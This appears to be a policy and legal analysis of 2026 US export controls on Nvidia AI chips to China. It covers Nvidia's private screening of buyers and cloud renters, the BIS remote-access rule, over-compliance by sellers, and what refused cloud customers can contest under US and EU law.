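The United States has limited sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have found ways around the limits. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to Stan.

In July, the Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia after pressure from Washington (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). Nvidia tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its previous customers there lost their clearance. They could reapply if they made changes. That gave them some recourse, but Nvidia would be reviewing its own decision, and a company can make the right changes only if it knows why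 it lost clearance.

The list helped enforce an existing law, which required a US licence to move an advanced chip from Malaysia to China. The law did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its 2009 opinion that export rules did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. ServerNews, citing the Financial Times, reports that smuggling fell after Nvidia introduced the list, and that Chinese technology companies had to look for foreign capacity to rent. Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle, and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, obtained access to 36,000 through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm.

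On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was limiting rentals as well. Five people told the newspaper that cloud firms would have to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to Stan. Nvidia's sales staff passed on the condition orally, and it applied to new contracts with customers worldwide. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the condition when asked by the news agency AFP.

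A company in Singapore said of Nvidia's limits, "It will definitely hurt business," and said that non-Chinese customers were hard to find (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

By late November Nvidia had acknowledged such a limit. Stan writes that the company had said it would not sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. But accounts differ on whether the limit applies to services, as in the first report, to revenue, as in Udinmwen's account, or to chips, as in Nvidia's later statement. Suppose a neocloud rents 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to Chinese customers at $7.19 an hour each and 6,000 H100s to everyone else at $2.35. Its Chinese customers use 40% of its chips and provide 67% of its revenue. The firm would meet a limit based on chips but exceed one based on revenue, and a phone call from a salesperson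 may not settle which applies.

### The BIS rule of November 19

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, and it took effect three days later. An agency normally considers public comments on a proposal before issuing a final rule. BIS instead issued an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency considers comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the earlier round of comments. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

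The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips when the shipper has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies based in China or another listed place. The bureau decides applications case by case.

Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from evidence that a firm deliberately avoided finding out. A seller that suspects a data centre of serving large Chinese customers therefore can't protect itself by not asking.

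The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Newer chips score higher, so fewer are needed to reach it. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s running for a year would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ used in California's SB 53. If the start-up that ordered 4,000 H100s were headquartered in Shenzhen, its order would be more than five times the limit.

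To stop cloud firms from staying under the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites, the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected cloud firms, apparently without any of them needing a licence. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, and if it connected the sites to do so, they might count as linked.

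The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre abroad later starts giving Chinese companies more than the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster says the duty applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who took no part in the original purchase. It also applies to foreign-made servers that contain the chips, however small the chips' share of the product.

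Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China or the other listed places. This check is broader than the licence test, which depends only on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. For example, a start-up with headquarters in California would not count as Chinese under the licence test if a Shanghai fund owned 5% of it. But a provider following the due diligence rule abroad would probably find the fund and might decide that the order was not worth the trouble.

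Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore rent a large cluster to recommend videos, but the licence requirement would apply if it used the same cluster to train a chatbot.

BIS applies a broader restriction to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Advanced chips bound for these countries now need a licence whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners or customers therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import without one.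 BIS also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face penalties such as import restrictions.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. A cloud firm that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to argue about past as well as future contracts.

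### The sellers' ban and the customer lists

A week after the rule took effect, CNBC reported that sellers would supply no Nvidia chips to neoclouds with any Chinese customers. According to Stan, the report cited two people familiar with the matter, and neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department immediately responded. These sellers were going beyond Nvidia's own limit, so a neocloud could meet that limit and still be unable to buy from a distributor.

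According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), The Information then reported that a neocloud must name its customers and say how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates it any chips. The Information also reported that Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment.

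Nvidia needs the names of its customers' customers if it must investigate them, but the list also has commercial value because it helps Nvidia judge which neoclouds have real demand. Nvidia's power to reclaim chips when a building project runs late is likewise unrelated to China. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* notes that Huang has always watched closely how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud customers. Nvidia already wanted to approve tenants under its AI Compute Partnership, and it has promised money to many neoclouds, so it would have reasons to ask for the names even without an export rule.

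Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal cites. If the halt made no exceptions, it also stopped deliveries to American-owned data centres that BIS had exempted.

### The public threshold and the private rules

| Rule | Who set it | When | Limit | Published? |
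|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-buyer list | Nvidia | Reported in July | Asian firms off the list cannot buy | No |
| 51% rule | Nvidia | Reported November 3 | Chinese customers get less than half | No |
| Remote-access rule | BIS | In force November 19 | About 760 H100s for Chinese companies without a licence | Yes |
| Ban on Chinese customers | Some sellers | Reported November 26 | No capacity for Chinese companies | No |
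| Customer lists | Nvidia | Reported late November | No known limit | No |

BIS set an absolute limit and Nvidia set a share, so which is stricter depends on the size of the cloud firm. Assuming that Nvidia counts chips, its 51% rule would let a neocloud with 20,000 H100s at one site rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, almost 13 times the number that BIS allows without a licence. A neocloud with 1,000 H100s could rent them only 490 under Nvidia's rule, although BIS would allow about 760. The two limits are equal for a firm with roughly 1,550 chips. Below that size, Nvidia prohibited some rentals that BIS chose to allow in the rule it wrote two weeks later.

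A share is also an odd measure of security risk, because it lets the largest cloud firms supply Chinese developers with the largest clusters. It makes more sense if Nvidia was worried about its customers' dependence on China, or wanted to reassure Washington without losing too many sales. Nvidia did not say which of these, if either, was its reason. In its statement on the report, it said only that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology.

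The argument from mandate depends partly on when Nvidia acted. Nvidia made the approved-buyer list under an existing law on shipments, although it decided for itself who posed a risk. When it introduced the 51% rule, cloud rental was still outside export controls, according to BIS's published view. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide, and it did not put a new control on remote access in place until November 2026. During that time, Nvidia's sales staff, possibly with encouragement from officials, were setting policy on a question the government had not settled.

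The later private conditions have a better claim to public authority. Customer lists are a plausible way to do the due diligence that BIS now requires, though the reported demand may well cover American customers too. The sellers' ban is harder to justify. A seller breaks the rule only if it has knowledge at the time of the transaction, and BIS makes the data centre responsible for licensing later changes of use. At least outside the five named countries, no licence is needed for a neocloud that rents 100 H100s to a Chinese university and no chips to other Chinese customers. Yet under the ban, the neocloud would lose its supply of chips over that one contract.

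Sellers may have chosen a total ban because they can enforce it just by checking a list for Chinese names. To enforce the BIS threshold, a seller would need to know how many chips each Chinese customer uses and which data centres are linked, and those facts could change every month.

### Why a careful seller refuses lawful customers

The sellers' ban can be perfectly rational for them. A seller that serves the wrong customer may face a heavy penalty, while one that refuses a lawful customer loses only the profit on that sale. If it cares only about money, it will refuse a customer when

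chance of a breach × cost of a breach > profit from the customer.

Sellers would refuse small customers first. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach would cost the seller $500 million. If the chance of a breach is above 0.4%, a customer that brings in $2 million of profit is not worth serving, because the expected loss is greater than the profit. For one that brings in $200 million, the seller would tolerate a chance of up to 40%.

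Suppose 100 small customers each carry a 1% risk. The seller expects one of them to cause a breach, costing $500 million, while all 100 together would earn it $200 million. It refuses them all, though about 99 would have done nothing wrong. It would accept a single $200 million customer with the same 1% risk, although that customer would probably have far more chips to misuse. Banks have reacted similarly to money-laundering penalties, closing the accounts of whole groups, such as money-transfer businesses, instead of checking each one.

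Cheap and reliable checks can change the result. If a $500,000 investigation reduced a small customer's risk from 1% to 0.1%, the expected penalty would fall to $500,000. The seller would then serve the customer, because it would make about $1 million. If the investigation cost $2 million, the seller would refuse the customer without investigating. It would investigate the large customer in either case.

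The calculation holds only if the penalty is about the same for every customer. US export law caps the civil fine for each violation at twice the value of the transaction, or a few hundred thousand dollars if that is more. Such a fine grows with the sale, so it alone would not make small customers less attractive. The $500 million better represents losses that do not depend on the size of the sale, such as a criminal prosecution, an export ban, or the anger of officials who decide on the seller's next licence. A company whose main business is selling Nvidia chips could easily fear those losses more than a fine.

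The sellers' reported ban and Nvidia's reported halt on shipments to four countries both fit this reasoning, but neither proves that small customers suffer most. The ban applied to Chinese companies of every size, and there are no public figures on which lost access first. Still, a cloud firm that has to bring its Chinese business below half would have good commercial reasons to keep a customer like Tencent and drop a few dozen small ones.

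### Did the screening work?

Supporters of control through suppliers can point to quick results. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the BIS rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Asian data centres have started seeking American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. These changes suggest a good deal of computing power lost its intended users within weeks.

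The price fall helps developers elsewhere, since a start-up renting 4,000 B300s for a year would now pay about $19 million less than a month earlier. Cloud firms and Nvidia bear the cost. Faisal reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimates the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, and that shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave had fallen by 26.7% and 19.9% since November 13. With that much at stake, Nvidia would probably not have kept Chinese customers out voluntarily, which supports Kraakman's view that some gatekeepers need a legal duty.

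The rule may not explain the whole fall in rental prices. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and even before these resales some start-ups had rented more than they needed. If too many data centres were opening at once, prices might have fallen anyway.

The timing also suggests that the public rule had more effect than the private ones. The reported wave of resales came after BIS acted, not in the two weeks after the news of Nvidia's quota. That quota applied only to new contracts and still allowed Chinese customers to make up almost half of a cloud firm's business. The best evidence that private screening worked is the reported fall in smuggling after July, but smuggling is hard to measure, and the prosecutions earlier in the year may have deterred some smugglers.

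Smuggling into China continues. ServerNews reports that a B300 server with an official price of about $600,000 sold there for $2.8 million. Downing (2026) argues in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that renting abroad and buying permitted chips are both becoming harder for Chinese firms. The B300 price fits that argument, because buyers do not pay more than four times the official price for something they can easily get. But it also offers smugglers up to $2.2 million per server before expenses, and that reward may grow as legal routes narrow.

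The controls also seem to have changed how Chinese companies get computing power. Tighter checks on buyers pushed them towards renting, and the limits on renting may push them towards smuggled chips, many small rentals or Chinese-made chips. China was already favouring its own manufacturers before the screening, having banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres about a year earlier, but the screening leaves Chinese developers with fewer reasons to resist that policy.

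The critics' strongest evidence is how Nvidia and the sellers made their decisions. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many of the Asian firms it dropped in July had done anything wrong. The list was a success if most were fronts for smugglers, but it did a lot of harm for a modest gain if most were ordinary businesses with poor paperwork. The same fall in smuggling could have followed in either case. BIS, by contrast, published a threshold that cloud firms can calculate and criticise, although the agency asked for criticism only after the rule was in force.

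### From nationality to safety

A government that wanted to regulate AI safety through suppliers could learn from the speed of Nvidia's screening. If chip sellers can stop neoclouds from serving Chinese companies, they could also stop neoclouds from serving developers that have not passed a safety review. That condition would apply to every firm that depends on Nvidia.

Over-compliance would carry over too, and would probably be worse. A seller can check whether a customer is Chinese by looking up its headquarters and tracing its parent company, but before training, nobody can be very confident whether the start-up's model has a 0.1% or a 2% chance of causing serious harm. A seller that will accept no more than 0.4% could refuse because of that uncertainty alone.

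Customer lists would help much less with checking safety than they do with checking nationality. Under the BIS rule, a large Chinese customer needs a licence because of who it is, so a provider mostly needs to know the customer's name and number of chips, which don't show whether a model will be safe.

The exemption for recommender systems comes closest to a safety check, because it depends on what the chips are used for. If ByteDance tells a cloud firm that its cluster recommends videos, the firm normally has to decide whether to believe it without reading the code, and customers have a reason to claim the exemption. How BIS and the data centres handle such claims in 2027 will be useful evidence on whether providers can verify the purpose of a job. If providers cannot distinguish a recommender from a chatbot, they are unlikely to be able to tell whether a chatbot is dangerous.

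The public authority behind the screening would not extend to a safety condition either, because export law gives nobody power over an ordinary American start-up. If Nvidia imposed such a condition, it would be a private company restricting something the law allowed, as it was with its 51% rule in early November.

The case also provides little evidence about favouritism, because Nvidia gave up revenue by screening and did so under government pressure. An American start-up that a competitor refused to serve would be better able to complain than a Chinese company, which has little support in Congress. The start-up could go to its senator, a newspaper or a court.

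A developer refused over a safety concern could often fix the problem. A start-up that lacked a particular security measure or test, for example, could correct that and apply again if the supplier told it what was missing. Explaining the BIS rule to a Chinese company would not get it any chips, because it cannot easily move its own headquarters and its parent's to another country.

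## What a refused customer can learn and contest

In the United States, no general law requires a cloud firm or chipmaker to explain why it refuses a customer. The start-up that received a one-line refusal of its order for 4,000 H100 chips can ask for reasons, complain or sue, but it is unlikely to get the chips that way. Its position would be stronger if it already had a contract, and slightly stronger still if it were in the European Union.

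### Refusal before there is a contract

The start-up has signed nothing, so the cloud firm has no contract to break. The start-up can ask the firm to reconsider, but the firm does not have to answer. Nvidia reportedly let the Asian buyers it had dropped reapply. If a salesperson firmly promised the capacity and the start-up spent money relying on that promise, an American court might make the firm compensate it. Courts in several EU countries can also award damages against a company that breaks off negotiations in bad faith. Either claim could easily take a year or more, and a successful one would normally bring the start-up money rather than chips.

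Discrimination law offers more, though only in unusual cases. Section 1981, a US civil rights statute, forbids private firms to refuse a contract because of race, which the Supreme Court has read to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics. If a screening tool flagged the start-up because its American founder has a Chinese surname, a court could order the firm to deal with the start-up on the same terms as anyone else. But the start-up would have to prove that the firm would otherwise have accepted it, which is hard without knowing why the firm refused. The statute also does not cover a refusal based on where an investor has its headquarters.

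### What cloud contracts allow

Suppose another cloud firm accepts the order, then cuts the start-up off two months into training. The start-up now has a contract, but the cloud firm probably wrote most of it. AWS (2026), Google (2025) and Microsoft publish standard terms for their clouds, as does the neocloud CoreWeave (*Terms of Service*, 2022). A customer spending $82 million a year could probably negotiate some changes. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is an example of what a very large customer can get.

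| Contract | When the provider may suspend at once | Duty to explain a suspension | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk, possible liability, material breach, unpaid bills | Notice only | 12 months' fees; nothing for lost profits or downtime |
| Microsoft (Azure) | When it reasonably believes it must; otherwise it gives notice first | Notice only | 12 months' fees; nothing for lost profits or business interruption |
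| Google Cloud | Security, legal duty, breach of listed restrictions | Yes, on request, unless the law forbids it | 12 months' fees; nothing for lost profits |
| CoreWeave, standard | Material violation of its terms, unpaid bills | None stated | 12 months' fees |
| CoreWeave, OpenAI | Legal orders, binding regulatory demands, events outside its control | Yes, all relevant information, unless the law forbids it | Confidential cap, lifted for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

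The standard terms leave a lot to the provider's judgement. AWS may suspend a customer whose use of the service "could subject" AWS or anyone else to liability, and a cautious compliance officer could find that risk in many large training runs. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities". If an official telephoned AWS with a request about the start-up, AWS could end the contract that day without breaking it, even if there were no legal order.

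Under Google's terms, a customer that violates the acceptable use policy has 24 hours to fix the violation. Google can probably skip this period when it wants to, because another clause lets it suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of a list of restrictions, including a ban on violating the policy. Google's promise to give the basis for a suspension is more useful, but it does not cover turning down a new customer or ending a contract on 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that Google had added a right to terminate immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's breach cannot be fixed.

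Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary when a customer breaks its acceptable use policy. But its subscription agreement allows it to delete the customer's data if the customer has not fully dealt with the problem within 60 days of the suspension. That data can include a half-trained model, which can be worth more to a developer than the remaining machine time. AWS normally gives a departing customer 30 days to retrieve its data, but doesn't promise this if AWS ended the contract for cause or at a government's request.

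CoreWeave's standard terms can also be expensive for a customer that has reserved chips in advance. If CoreWeave cancels the order over a material violation, it refunds the unused part of the price but recalculates the used part at its on-demand rate, which is usually higher. Suppose the start-up had paid $82 million for a year and CoreWeave cancelled after six months. The refund would be $41 million before the recalculation. If the on-demand rate were twice the contract rate, the extra charge for the first six months would also be $41 million, and the start-up would get nothing back.

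OpenAI negotiated most of this discretion away. CoreWeave must notify it immediately of any cause for suspension, help resolve it, and keep the interruption as short as possible. It cannot end the contract over OpenAI's unlawful use of the chips or breaches of the acceptable use policy. Its only remedy in those cases is to make OpenAI cover any resulting claims from third parties. CoreWeave can therefore enforce its own safety policy against a small developer, but against OpenAI it would generally need a legal order or a binding demand from a regulator. This is a single contract, but if other large labs have similar ones, private gatekeeping is weakest against the developers with the most capable models.

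### Enforcing the contract

An American customer of AWS generally has to take a dispute to arbitration, a private hearing with limited court review. The customer would first send AWS's registered agent a letter describing its claim. The arbitrator could then order AWS to restore service. The American Arbitration Association, which runs these cases, can appoint an emergency arbitrator within about a day, so a temporary order might come within weeks. A final award can easily take a year. Google's American customers go to court in Santa Clara County, California, and CoreWeave's in New York.

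In any of these places, the start-up must show that the provider had no contractual ground for cutting it off. American courts read a duty of good faith into most contracts but seldom let it override an express right to terminate. Winning may not help for long, since AWS and Google can then end the contract on 30 days' notice unless the start-up has negotiated a fixed term.

Two months into its contract, the start-up would have paid about $14 million, and that is the most AWS could owe it. The actual sum would probably be much smaller, because the agreement excludes lost profits and downtime, which are a developer's main losses when it has no chips. These limits do not protect AWS against an EU customer if AWS acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A copy of Microsoft's customer agreement attached to a British procurement notice contains a similar exception. Such an exception might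 well apply to a provider that suspended a customer while knowing it had no grounds.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, not an AI developer, but its case is a good test of how fast a court can act. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account late the next day. AWS said Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence, and that it had sent Parler 98 examples over several weeks.

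Parler went offline and sued in federal court on January 11. It argued that AWS owed it 30 days to correct any breach, and that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a competitor of Parler and a customer of AWS. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order AWS to restore service. The contract let AWS act immediately if Parler was in breach, and Parler had not denied being in breach. She found hardly any evidence of a conspiracy. She also gave less weight to the harm because Parler had conceded that money could make up for much of it. Parler returned on February 15 with another host. In March it dropped the federal case and sued in a state court.

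Ten days is quick for a court, and AWS had to explain itself to a forum that could question it, as Bovens's definition requires. But on the contract claim, the judge could only consider whether AWS had followed terms it had written itself. Her point about money is also worrying for other customers, because a court may refuse to restore service on the ground that damages would be enough, and the contract may then rule out most of those damages.

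AWS has since softened the clause it relied on against Parler. In 2021, it could terminate a contract immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend. Now it can terminate on those grounds only if the problem cannot be fixed or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. The change would not have kept Parler online, because AWS can still suspend a customer immediately.

### The duty to deal in US antitrust law

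A company can sue under antitrust law without having a contract, and it can seek an injunction and three times its losses. But American courts rarely force a firm to supply a rival. The best-known exception is Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands (1985). The owner of three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth for years. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $7.5 million because the company seemed willing to lose sales to hurt a competitor.

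In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability. Verizon had allegedly given rival telephone companies poor access to its network, which a telecoms statute required it to share. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Verizon had never shared the network voluntarily, so the Court could infer little about its motives from its reluctance, and regulators were already supervising access.

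Lower courts have since looked mainly for evidence that the monopolist used to deal with the plaintiff and that it stopped although dealing was profitable. A start-up that a cloud firm never accepted as a customer cannot show the first. A start-up cut off after two months can show earlier dealings but may be unable to prove that the firm gave up profit. The scarcity that tempts the firm to favour some customers also gives it a waiting list, so it loses very little profit by dropping one.

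A cloud firm's market share is also probably too small for such a claim. Nvidia is more likely to be a monopolist, but most start-ups have never dealt with it directly. A claim that several providers agreed to refuse the start-up would not require a monopolist, but separate decisions to follow the same export rule are not an agreement. Any of these cases would probably outlast the start-up's need for the chips. The joint ticket at Aspen ended in 1978, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 1985.

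### What EU law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving cloud customers a right to reasons. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts or suspends a customer must provide a clear and specific statement of reasons no later than when the restriction begins. The statement must include the facts, the law or contract term the service relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to contest the decision. The Act's preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, so cloud firms can owe this duty to customers in the EU.

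Article 17 covers only restrictions that a provider imposes because information supplied by the customer is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. A provider that suspends a start-up over illegal images in the start-up's training data must tell it why. The provider probably does not have to explain a restriction imposed because of an investor, an unpaid bill or the number of chips in use. The article is harder to apply when the provider thinks a model is dangerous, because the start-up supplied the code and data but the provider may object to what the chips are doing with them. The article does not cover applicants that have never used the service.

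If the provider ignores its duty to explain, the start-up can complain to a national regulator or claim compensation. The regulator can fine the provider, but the duty does not require the provider to restore access to the chips.

Articles 20 and 21 go further by requiring a free internal complaints system and letting users take disputes to certified outside bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide but cannot bind either side. These articles apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread their users' information to the public. The preamble excludes cloud services that only supply the computing behind someone else's website or app, so a French company that loses an $82 million cluster has fewer ways to complain than a person in Paris who is banned from Instagram.

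The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, mainly helps customers leave. A cloud customer can give two months' notice and take its data to another provider, but this right doesn't help a customer that wants to stay. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* (2025) includes the right but still requires the customer to pay every fee it has committed to. A start-up that left halfway through its one-year commitment would owe about $41 million for chips it no longer used.

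A less noticed part of the Data Act may be more useful. It makes certain unfair terms unenforceable when one business imposes them on another, and it presumes that a right to end a contract at unreasonably short notice is unfair unless there are serious grounds. Courts must consider whether the customer could switch to a comparable service. If no other cloud had spare capacity, the customer would have a good argument against a 30-day termination clause and could keep using the chips for longer. But the rule concerns terms about data, and it is unclear how much of a chip rental contract it covers.

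EU competition law is also somewhat more generous to refused customers than American law. Alphabet v. AGCM (2025) concerned Google's refusal to allow a car-charging app on Android Auto, its dashboard software. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company that has built a platform for outside developers may have to admit a developer even if it could survive without access. Clouds are open to outside developers too, so the start-up could try to extend this reasoning, but it would still have to prove dominance. The ruling came about seven years after the app's developer first asked for access, in 2018.

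### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, got its cloud services back in about eight days without winning a ruling. On July 18, 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft cut off services including Nayara's email. Nayara objected that neither American nor Indian law required this, that Microsoft was acting on its own reading of EU sanctions, and that Nayara could no longer reach its own data. On July 28 it announced a lawsuit in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft had restored the services by July 30, and the case ended without a decision on whether Microsoft had been entitled to withdraw them.

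The lawsuit may have helped, but Nayara also had unusual influence. It runs one of India's largest refineries and thousands of filling stations, and the Indian government had publicly opposed the sanctions. Like Parler, Nayara was not an AI developer, and a small developer would have far less influence and might have waited much longer for Microsoft to reconsider. The episode is better evidence of over-compliance than of what a lawsuit can achieve. Microsoft restored service quickly, which suggests that it had first been more cautious than the law required.

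### If a government agency had refused

Most US agencies would treat customers better than private gatekeepers do, as critics of those gatekeepers tend to assume. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies an application must normally give brief reasons promptly. A court can suspend the decision while the case continues, and can overturn it if it is arbitrary or has no adequate basis in the evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the export-control work of BIS, the agency that matters most for compute, from the ordinary rules on public comment, hearings and court review.

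BIS's own procedure is better for a licence applicant than any of the standard cloud contracts. Before refusing, BIS sends the applicant a letter with its reasons, as far as national security allows, and must say whether any changes would make the application acceptable. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its position, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary must give written reasons but has no fixed deadline, and an appeal does not normally suspend the decision.

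A developer that rents is in a much weaker position because it is not the applicant. Suppose the start-up is in Singapore and plans to rent chips that an exporter needs a licence to ship there. If BIS denies the licence, it writes to the exporter. The regulations let any person "directly and adversely affected" appeal, and the start-up could claim to be one. But BIS could reply that it refused the exporter, and that the start-up was affected only through its arrangement with the data centre. The start-up might also not hear of the denial in time to appeal, because the 2018 Act keeps licence applications largely confidential.

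If the data centre turns the start-up away to avoid the trouble of a licence application, there is no BIS decision to appeal. The start-up also cannot use the appeal procedure to challenge the remote-access rule itself, though it can send in comments.

The timetable would discourage even an applicant. BIS is supposed to resolve applications or refer them to the president within 90 days, not counting various pauses. If it took all 90 days to send its letter, and the applicant used the full time allowed to appeal, six months, or half the length of the start-up's contract, would pass before the Under Secretary began to consider the case.

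Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. In July 2020 BIS added Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, to the Entity List, a public list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. BIS cited forced labour, which the company denied. Esquel sued, claiming that BIS had exceeded its powers, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. Because the ordinary grounds of review were unavailable, Esquel had to show that BIS had clearly overstepped its authority, which is much harder than showing that it had made a mistake.

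A company with property in the United States has a stronger constitutional claim. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the same court reviewed a presidential order forcing a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Nearly two years after the order, it held that the company should first have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. An American start-up with a signed lease could try a similar argument if the government ordered its provider to cut it off, but not if the provider acted on its own policy. The Singaporean start-up, with no property in the United States, would probably have no such claim in either case.

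A public decision-maker offers more to those who deal with it directly, but a tenant usually has to rely on somebody else to do that. Moving a decision from Nvidia to BIS gives the start-up a published rule to read, which is a real gain, but hardly improves its chance of contesting how someone applies that rule. An agency that was subject to ordinary administrative law and dealt directly with developers would be a much bigger improvement.

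### Going elsewhere, and the risk of helping evaders

Defenders of the providers can reply that a customer with a choice of suppliers does not need an appeal. Parler found another host in five weeks, faster than most of these remedies would have worked. The argument is fairly strong now, because thousands of B300 chips have come onto the market since the BIS rule. The start-up could spend a few days calling brokers instead of several months on a lawsuit.

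Switching providers is a weaker remedy for a developer that loses its chips mid-project. Five weeks' rent on 4,000 H100s is about $7.9 million, and AWS may keep charging a customer during a suspension. The developer also needs its half-trained model, which may be on the old provider's machines. And if Nvidia's sellers set the condition that excluded the developer, the next neocloud will probably have the same condition.

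The other reply is that explanations help people evade the rules. A smuggler who learns that a screening tool traced one of its shareholders to Shenzhen can set up a new company with a different shareholder. Partly for this reason, American law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported as suspicious. A provider has a good case for keeping its detection methods secret, and a stronger one when the information came from an intelligence agency.

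A smuggler would learn little of use from most reasons, though, such as a lack of spare capacity, doubts about credit or a threshold that BIS has already published. Total silence may even harm honest applicants more than smugglers. A smuggler with five shell companies can submit five applications and compare the results, while a start-up that a screening tool has confused with another firm can apply only under its own name. Google already promises suspended customers a reason on request, and CoreWeave promised OpenAI all the information it had. Both make an exception where the law forbids disclosure, so providers evidently can explain their decisions without revealing every secret.

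## Rules that would make providers answerable, and alternatives to using them

Most complaints about providers concern decisions they make on their own judgement. When a published rule requires a cloud firm to refuse a customer, the firm has little to explain and few ways to favour a partner lab. So a government that wants to keep using access to compute as a control point must first decide how much judgement to leave to the provider.

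### Three designs and one refused start-up

Suppose a Singaporean fund owns 30% of the start-up that ordered 4,000 H100 chips, and the cloud firm's screening tool confuses the fund with a company in Shenzhen that has almost the same name.

If the provider decides whom to serve, the start-up gets its one-line refusal. It will hear about the Shenzhen company only if someone at the cloud firm chooses to mention it, and it can appeal only to the firm that made the mistake. The firm might correct the error in an afternoon or never look at it again, and another cloud firm using the same tool might repeat it. Governments may still like this design because it requires hardly any expertise within government.

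Now suppose the law forbids providers to supply more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations a year to any company that is on a published list or at least a quarter owned by a listed company. The provider works out that the order comes to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, finds what looks like the fund's name on the list and refuses, citing the entry. The start-up can reply with the fund's registration number, and the agency that keeps the list can confirm that the fund isn't on it, which should take a few days. If the agency had listed the fund itself by mistake, getting it removed could take months.

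People can still misread a published list. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report marked him as a possible match for a name on a US Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and it had put similar alerts in the files of more than 8,000 people (TransUnion v. Ramirez, 2021). But because the list was public, Ramirez could check it and show that he was not on it.

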